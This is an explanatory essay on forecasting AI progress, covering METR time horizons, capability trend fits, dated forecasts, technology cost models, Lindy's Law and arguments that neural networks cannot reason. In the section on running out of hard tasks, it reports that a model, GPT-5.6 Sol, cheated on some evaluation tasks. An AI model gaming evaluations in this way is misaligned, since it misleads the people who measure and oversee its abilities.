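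The fit uses no release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gave a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028. Capability also tracked METR's horizons closely enough for Ho and colleagues to translate the forecast into a 50% horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the forecast extends two fitted relationships well beyond the models used to fit them.

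When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend line to change slope once, the best fit put the change in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. They tested the method for false alarms on simulated data with no acceleration, and it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On its own, this result is fairly weak evidence of a speed-up. METR's horizons also began to grow faster, doubling every four months instead of every seven, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Because both measures follow many of the same models, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, but it does make it less likely that the speed-up is a quirk of one set of tests.

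The later part of the acceleration seems fairly clearly due to reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024, and every model that then set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale was a reasoning model. But the acceleration is estimated to have begun several months before o1, so either that date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

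One number per model leaves out differences between skills. Claude models, for example, tended to do better on programming than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Someone forecasting scores on a particular test therefore still needs to look at results on that test.

### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

Ho and colleagues tested their method on past data by fitting the trend up to September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. The small error is encouraging because they chose September 2024 as a hard case, when reasoning models were just arriving. However, they made the forecast in retrospect.

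In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% horizon for the end of that year. The best measured model was then at about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little under 20 hours, which Cotra raised to 24 because recent progress looked faster. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative and guessed the true horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

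Forecasts of the 80% horizon were also low. Todd reports that most participants in a forecasting panel expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. From GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025, that forecast implied a doubling every 5.6 months, about halfway between the seven-month and four-month trends. Todd predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and in October judged this on track. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% a year earlier.

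Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a programming test, by the end of August. The best score at publication was about 64%. In August, a commenter under tdo's post pointed out that it had reached only about 75%. In log-odds, the score had risen by 0.52, less than half the predicted 1.16. The scenario's horizon forecast assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Another commenter read its curve as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but METR's measurements had reached only three hours by April 2026.

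Reasoning from mechanism could also produce an overestimate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Such progress could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, when the best measured model managed a little over two. The post estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Extending the recent trend would have come much closer than the argument from reinforcement learning did.

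### Running out of hard tasks

METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Estimates below that limit had problems too. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long software engineering tasks at least some of the time, as Cotra notes, so a few results on the remaining tasks could change its estimated horizon substantially.

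The next models were even harder to measure. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those attempts and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Even the lowest is well above the 4.4 hours that doubling every seven months from March 2025 would give for June 2026, so that trend still looks too slow. The range is far too wide to show whether four-month doublings were right.

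That month METR also gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's predeployment evaluation of Mythos 5 (2026) called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. They were presumably also consistent with a faster one, though Anthropic shared some further evidence that supported METR's reading. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measurement was becoming more difficult.

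Longer tasks may not fully solve this. Cotra points out that people routinely divide a month-long project into parts but can rarely split an hour of debugging. If agents can handle 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects well, a horizon of 1,000 hours may not require much more skill than one of 80. Cotra doubts that dividing projects will work perfectly, but the trend line can't account for the possibility that it will work well.

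When forecasters cannot measure a horizon, they can also estimate it by converting a capability index into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares one such estimate with data from real work inside AI companies. The conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

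Much of that gap could come from the work itself. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has always said that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. A constant gap would not change the trend, just as a constant error in the human times does not. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons from June to October. Four months is a short record, but if that continues, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide even to the pace of change at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks there, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

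### A new slope or noise

In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the old rate, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the two trends. Progress continued at the faster rate, which Todd says is why many of the forecasts were too low.

Doubting the new slope was reasonable at the time. On METR's original tasks, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which still included the long-run figure of 196. The interval excluded the old rate only with the new tasks, published in January 2026, which narrowed it to between 107 and 161 days. The halfway number was harder to defend. For December 2026, the midpoint between 3 and 5.25 doublings gives a horizon of about 17 hours, which neither trend predicted. Someone who thought both trends equally likely should have given substantial probability to horizons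 near 8 hours and near 38 hours, then moved towards one of them as new models came out.

Forecasters at the end of 2026 face a similar choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate does not necessarily conflict with the unbroken trend in the broader indexes that Techkoll reports, because the two findings cover different companies and dates. Forecasters would need a reason to think that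 other companies are speeding up in the same way before extending Anthropic's faster pace to the whole industry.

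## Why trends persist and when they break

How much to trust an AI trend depends partly on how often past technological trends have continued. AI's record is too short to show this, but other technologies have decades of data, which researchers have used to grade thousands of simulated forecasts.

The case for extrapolation is that a trend already reflects all its causes, including the ones nobody has identified. A forecaster who reasons from mechanism has to pick out the important causes, guess how each will change, and combine their effects, and can make mistakes at every step.

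### A random walk with drift

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) generalised it to any technology whose cost falls by a fairly steady percentage each year. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price one year, the price resumes its fall from the higher level instead of dropping back to the old trend line.

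To forecast m years ahead, a forecaster averages the last n yearly changes to estimate the drift, then adds m times that average to the latest log cost. The m shocks still to come contribute mσ² to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/n, and repeating that mistake for m years contributes m²σ²/n. The total is:

σ²(m + m²/n)

With ten past changes and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is σ²(5 + 25/10) = 7.5σ², so the standard deviation is about 2.7σ. The forecaster must also estimate σ from the same ten changes, which raises the expected squared error by a factor of 9/7, to about 9.6 times the estimated σ². Farmer and Lafond put σ at 0.15 for solar panels, the value in the last column below.

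| Years ahead (m) | Future shocks (m) | Error in the drift (m²/10) | Total, in units of σ² | Typical error in the cost if σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | a factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | a factor of 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | a factor of 3.2 |

Solar panels got about 10% cheaper a year. Based on that record, the best guess is that in five years they will cost 61% of today's price, with about a two in three chance that they will cost between 40% and 91% of it.

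Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. At each point in the past, using only the data available at the time, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the variance widens the range for the solar price to between 34% and 108% of today's. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that progress was slightly slower than predicted.

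Some of these trends did break, and the errors include those breaks. But the test probably makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop.

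Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they fitted the drift to more years, at least up to 16. That finding would have favoured METR's long-run trend over the faster one that began in 2024, but the long-run trend did worse. They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Their fitted line would give σ of about 0.9 for a quantity that doubles every seven months, so a forecast one year ahead would typically miss by a factor of about 2.5. METR's seven-month trend was too low by a factor of four after 11 months, which is a large miss by comparison but not an extraordinary one. The comparison is rough, because their data cover costs rather than task lengths and include no technology that improved that fast.

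### Trends against experts

Under Wright's law, a rival to Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It therefore predicts cost from a driver of progress, production, instead of from time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ranked several such laws on past data and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two laws are almost indistinguishable because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law misses, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. Knowing the driver therefore improves forecasts little as long as the driver stays on its own trend.

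*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both laws against expert elicitations, in which specialists give probability ranges for future costs. It checked forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, even though the experts could have looked up the trend. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the research institutions.

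Both methods were too pessimistic about costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than expected from past data because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. They also caution against generalising from six related technologies over at most ten years.

Other comparisons show larger misses by experts. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), specialists' forecast for the cost of wind power in 2050 was half what specialists had forecast five years earlier. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk getting "laughed out of the room" if they predict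 an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. If he is right, some of these experts may have known the trend but been afraid to extend it.

### The flattening curve

Exponential growth eventually slows, and the curve becomes a sigmoid, or S-shape. Critics therefore object that AI progress may flatten before it reaches the level a forecaster predicts. The blogger Scott Alexander answered this objection in two posts in May 2026.

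*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that the curve will flatten but argues that nobody can say when. Alexander lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would change. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, energy forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would stop accelerating, and a team at Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's data in early 2026, just before a new model's result departed from it.

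The mathematics supports Alexander here. A standard S-curve with ceiling L grows at the rate k(1 − y/L), where y is the current level and k is the initial growth rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than at the start. If METR's doubling time had been 131 days, it would have lengthened to about 146, well inside its confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The data could therefore look exponential with only about three doublings left before the ceiling. But this also means a good exponential fit is no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

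Alexander's examples are all failed predictions that a trend would flatten, and he doesn't count the successful ones. He does describe one real plateau, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of one kind of engine and nobody would pay for the next. Trends can also break upward, as energy costs did. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of space launches has fallen faster with experience since about 2010. Knowing only that a trend will eventually change gives a forecaster little reason to lower a near-term forecast rather than raise it.

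Alexander recommends using Lindy's Law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule, a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander uses a version in which a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

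That figure depends heavily on the starting date. It is 12.5% counting from the ImageNet result in 2012 and 50% counting from the 2024 change of slope, which is arguably the date to use when extending the faster trend. Lindy's Law is a useful check on certainty that a trend will continue or that it will break, but it can't give a precise probability when people can reasonably date the same trend from 2012, 2019 or 2024. Alexander presents it as a last resort and says that the best way to predict a turn is to understand the process fully.

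In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects another method to take over if language models stall short of human-level AI. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old, so Lindy's Law gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. It gives the same chance of an advance as important as deep learning within five years. Alexander also predicts that if scaling fails, companies will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and progress will then resume at the same rate from where it stopped.

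This has happened at least once on a small scale, since reasoning models raised task scores while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The claim is weaker as a general rule. Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Lindy's Law also gives only a 10% chance of a transformer-sized advance in the next year, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of a few months. Alexander would presumably answer that companies have had no reason to look hard for a replacement while scaling still works. That could well be true, but it is a claim about what drives research, so the defence of extrapolation here depends on mechanism-informed judgment.

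### Go, Hanson's estimate and Atari

Extrapolation can mislead when the causes of a trend change, as a 2014 forecast about the board game Go shows. Rémi Coulom, who designed one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

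Forecasts from the ratings of Go programs depended on which years were extended. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) shows the program Zen rising from 1-dan to 5-dan, both amateur ranks, between 2009 and 2012. Progress then slowed, and by January 2016 an experimental version of Zen had only briefly reached about 7-dan. Someone extending the slow years could easily have believed Coulom's forecast of a decade. But Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by only one year. Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, doubted that any careful fit would have given a decade. Experts disagreed too. Michael Bowling, who had built a leading poker program, said in 2015 that Go would take five years at most.

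AlphaGo also had far more staff and computing power than earlier programs. DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people to it, while one or two worked on Facebook's Go program. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. DeepMind's tests showed that extra hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly from amateur to professional strength. Before the match with Lee, Brundage extrapolated from these results to the longer thinking time the match would allow and got a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's level. Extrapolating from computing power gave a much better forecast than extrapolating from the date, though DeepMind was also improving the program's methods.

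In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson guessed that work on probability had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few veterans of the field roughly agreed. At a constant speed, the remaining distance would take another 380 years if the field had covered 5%, or 180 if it had covered 10%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later applied the method to estimates from about 15 experts whom Hanson had asked by 2017 and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

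The same page applies the method to the 2016 survey behind Grace and colleagues' paper and gets 36 years. Much of the difference seems to come from the period people were averaging over. The answers of researchers with at least 20 years in their field, of whom there were only eight, implied 142 years, and the answers of those with less than ten implied 24. Two-thirds of all respondents said progress had sped up.

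Hanson's forecast was about human-level ability in general, so 2026 is too early to score it fully, but the answers about particular fields have held up badly. In 2013 Claire Cardie said natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, which implies another 80 years at the same pace. Within ten years, chatbots could converse fluently on most subjects. The method extrapolated from respondents' impressions rather than measurements, and it averaged over two decades that ended just as deep learning took off. A longer record helps only if the process that produced it is still the same, and by 2016 some of Hanson's respondents were reporting a noticeable acceleration over the previous five years.

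Brundage's forecasts of Atari scores had more mixed results. Researchers test learning programs on several dozen Atari video games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. In 2016 Brundage extended the trend to forecast a best median score of 190–250% by the end of the year, which was about right. For the end of 2017, Brundage gave an 80% chance of a median between 300% and 500%, a 60% chance of a median between 400% and 500%, and a 60% chance of a mean between 1,500% and 4,000%.

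All three forecasts came true. The Ape-X system reached a median of 434%, but it used much more computing power than earlier systems. The best median with comparable resources was 223%. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) quotes Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs, who thought all three would have failed if everyone had used the same amount of computing power.

Brundage's 12 forecasts for 2017 had an average Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from saying 50% every time. The three taken from the Atari trends averaged 0.12, and the other nine averaged 0.26. If those three forecasts had required equal computing power, they would have averaged 0.45. Among the other nine, Brundage gave a 70% chance that programs would greatly surpass people at one especially hard game, Montezuma's Revenge, and a 60% chance that researchers would essentially solve speech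 recognition. Both forecasts failed, which Brundage attributed to trusting a few optimistic experts too much.

### When to leave the trend

In each case, the result depended on which trend the forecaster extended and whether the effort and computing power behind it were about to change. Go programs improved suddenly when a large company started working on them. Hanson's averages came from years when researchers trained small models on little data. The Atari trend continued partly because researchers spent more on it. Before extending a trend over time, a forecaster should check whether its inputs are likely to keep growing at the same rate. If they aren't, plotting progress against the inputs, as scaling laws do, is better.

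To justify departing from a trend, a forecaster needs to know what drives it and also that the driver will change, roughly when, and by how much. Brundage reports that at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's first win, experts on game-playing AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress in computer Go. They were right about the mechanism, but they could use it to predict a date only if they knew what Google was planning.

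Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough to show that a trend can't last. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) discusses an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly elevenfold a year. Computers were not getting cheaper anywhere near that fast, so spending had to keep multiplying, which no budget can sustain for long. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post, reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel expected the trend to stop soon. Sarma and colleagues put growth for leading models since 2010 at four to six times a year. Extending the elevenfold trend would therefore have been a mistake, either because growth slowed or because the 2018 estimate, which used AlphaGo's successor as its endpoint, was too high.

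Limits on supply are harder to judge. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency as reasons why a cost might stop falling. Solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon had become expensive, and Gambhir warned that there could be a level below which they would not fall. Yet *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many forecasts for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic. A shortage gives producers a reason to expand supply or use less of the material, so it may interrupt a trend without ending it.

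Experts can also help to choose a trend when a technology is too new to have one. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked specialists to rate how complex a design was and how much each installation needed customising, rather than to estimate its cost. Specialists can judge these two characteristics reliably. Sievert and colleagues then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual ones.

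## Arguments that neural networks cannot understand or reason

The best-known arguments from mechanism hold that neural networks lack something that understanding and reasoning require. If so, the rising trend in their scores will stop wherever the missing component becomes necessary, and extrapolation will give no warning. Most versions of the argument have four steps:

1. A neural network learns which words, pixels or other signals tend to occur together.
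2. Understanding and reasoning need something more, such as symbols that follow rules, a model of how the world works, or abstract concepts.
3. Learning associations will not produce that extra component, no matter how much data the network sees.
4. Tasks that need the component will therefore stay out of reach.

The rule "if x is y's sibling, then y is x's sibling" illustrates what critics mean by symbols. It works for any x and y, including people nobody has mentioned before. A system that had only learned which names tend to appear together would have no basis for making this inference about a new name.

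Step 3 fails if a network has to build the missing component to become very good at prediction, and step 4 fails if a network can do the task without that component. Either failure makes the forecast wrong, and it is hard to tell from the network's behavior which one happened.

Critics have used the argument to support three different forecasts, often in the same essay.

| Forecast | What would refute it |
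|---|---|
| AI will not do this task (by some date) | Any AI system doing it, however it works |
| Scaling alone will not be enough to do it | A bigger model doing it, trained the same way on more data |
| This line of research will not reach general intelligence | General intelligence arriving through it |

If AI does a task that a critic said it could not do, but does it with the help of a new method, the critic was wrong about the task but may still be right that scaling alone is not enough. It is too early to score the forecast about general intelligence, and success at any one task is only weak evidence against it.

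### Common sense and siblings

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A typical question asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. Levesque and colleagues designed the questions so that a huge collection of English text might not help much in answering them.

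For a few years, programs did poorly on the Winograd Schema Challenge. At a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58%, not much better than guessing. Language models trained on huge collections of text then improved quickly. GPT-2 scored about 71% in early 2019, and by the end of that year a model with extra training on similar questions had passed 90%, close to human scores.

Some of that success came from shortcuts. The extra training came from WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems whose designers had filtered out questions with giveaway word associations. On WinoGrande, the same kind of model got 79%, against 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, so the harder version stayed difficult for only a few years longer. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern, Gary Marcus and others conceded that AI systems had beaten the original test,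 but doubted that those systems had common sense.

They may have been right to doubt it, but their point is about what the test measured. The forecast that a large body of text would be little help held for about seven years. The systems that refuted it were mostly bigger versions of earlier language models, trained on more text, so this case also counts against the view that scaling can't produce this sort of ability.

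Marcus's own essays are harder to score. In a 2012 essay he doubted that networks would cope with ideas like "sibling", but he named no test. Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues happened to supply one in their 2024 paper *Alice in Wonderland*. They told language models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is also his sister. Most leading models usually got this wrong, and even the best often did. Reasoning models, which arrived later that year, mostly got the original question right. A weak form of Marcus's claim about siblings therefore held up for 12 years.

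Gary Marcus's 2018 essay listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its trouble with open-ended inference and its inability to separate causes from correlations. It concluded that other techniques would have to supplement deep learning if AI was to become general. That conclusion is a forecast about how to reach general intelligence, and it doesn't predict how well networks will do at any particular task.

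The third essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in March 2022. In it, Marcus wrote that deep learning works best when rough results will do, and that the systems of the time often made stupid errors. He also called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and argued that getting better at predicting words is not the same as comprehension. In 2024, he reviewed the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked nearly every line as still true or still open.

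### Learning about the world from text

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the argument with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, but it has never seen anything they write about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

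Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They argue that a system trained only on words cannot learn this relation. They also asked GPT-2 what someone with only sticks should do when chased by a bear, and it replied with nonsense.

Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, which refutes the prediction that someone in an emergency would notice that the system didn't understand. It doesn't refute the claim about meaning, which concerns what a system has learned rather than how useful its answers are. The octopus analogy probably misled people because the octopus had read only two islanders' messages, while a language model is trained on text from millions of people, including plenty of advice on bear attacks. Many recent models also learn from images, and Bender and Koller allowed that such data could supply some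 meaning.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text explains this. About a year later, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

LeCun may have been right that nobody had written down the fact in his table example, but people have written a great deal about trays, trucks and tablecloths, and a network can learn a general pattern from such cases. He used the example to support his broader view that human-level AI will need models of the world learned from video and similar data, but that view does not depend on it. He has since left Meta to build such models.

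Kenneth Li and colleagues tested step 3 more directly in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. Its internal activity encoded which pieces were where, and when the researchers edited that encoding to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This shows that a network can learn a model of something it has never seen just by predicting sequences, which step 3 rules out. Othello is far simpler than the physical world, though, and the result does not prove that language models contain a good model of the world.

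### Puzzles that memory cannot solve

François Chollet, whose remark about diminishing returns opened Marcus's 2018 essay, designed a test on which training on more text should help little. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of how many it already has. Each puzzle in his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to another grid. Nearly every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles is of little use.

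An enormous increase in training compute raised scores on the test only slightly, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a real breakthrough. He also guessed that o3 would score under 30% on the next version of the test, and it scored about 3%.

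Chollet's explanation, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, is a shift towards test-time adaptation, in which a system adapts to each new problem as it works on it instead of relying only on what it learned in training. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, considers reasoning systems an advance comparable to the invention of language models but thinks AGI (artificial general intelligence) still needs new ideas.

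The newer versions of the ARC benchmark did not last as long. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Contest entries have to run offline, without the largest commercial models.

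| Version | Launched | Task | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024); 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026); 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Small games without instructions | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, with an adapter) |

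AI took about five years to pass 80% on the first version, 11 months on the second and less than six months on the third, if results with an adapter count.

It is still disputed whether scores obtained with software added around a model should count. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to explore a game, work out the goal and plan a route to it. Under the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep from one move to the next, while an adapter also preserves its private reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected that the standard set-up understated an earlier model's score. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting it inside a larger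 agent system.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. By that standard, the adapter results seem legitimate. They also suggest that some of the low scores measured how much a model could remember between moves rather than how well it could reason.

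According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Critics had said that a network would need symbols for tasks like this, and the model does seem to have used them. But it learned to write them itself, contrary to step 3 of the argument about symbols.

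Hand-coded symbolic systems can also work, up to a point. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver they wrote without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This is some evidence that the two approaches complement each other, though the 2026 winner did far better than the combination.

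### Two bets

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet against an argument of this kind. Image generators of the time could draw a fox and an astronaut but often put the lipstick on the wrong one. A reader called Vitor thought this showed that they had no internal model of the world, and that truly fixing it would be about as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander expected bigger models to fix it, because he had noticed that newer language models could handle many of the questions Marcus and Davis had used to show the failings of older ones.

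They bet $100 on five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. To win, Alexander needed an image generator to get at least three of the five right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. But Imagen did not generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead, and readers disputed whether the details were right. Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms before the deadline.

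Extrapolation predicted performance on the task better than the mechanism argument did. The bet was a poorer test of whether size alone would be enough, because GPT-4o generates images differently from the 2022 systems.

Marcus has also been willing to bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecast of AGI by 2029. Musk did not take the bet. In December 2024 Marcus found a taker in Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

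- follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
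- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

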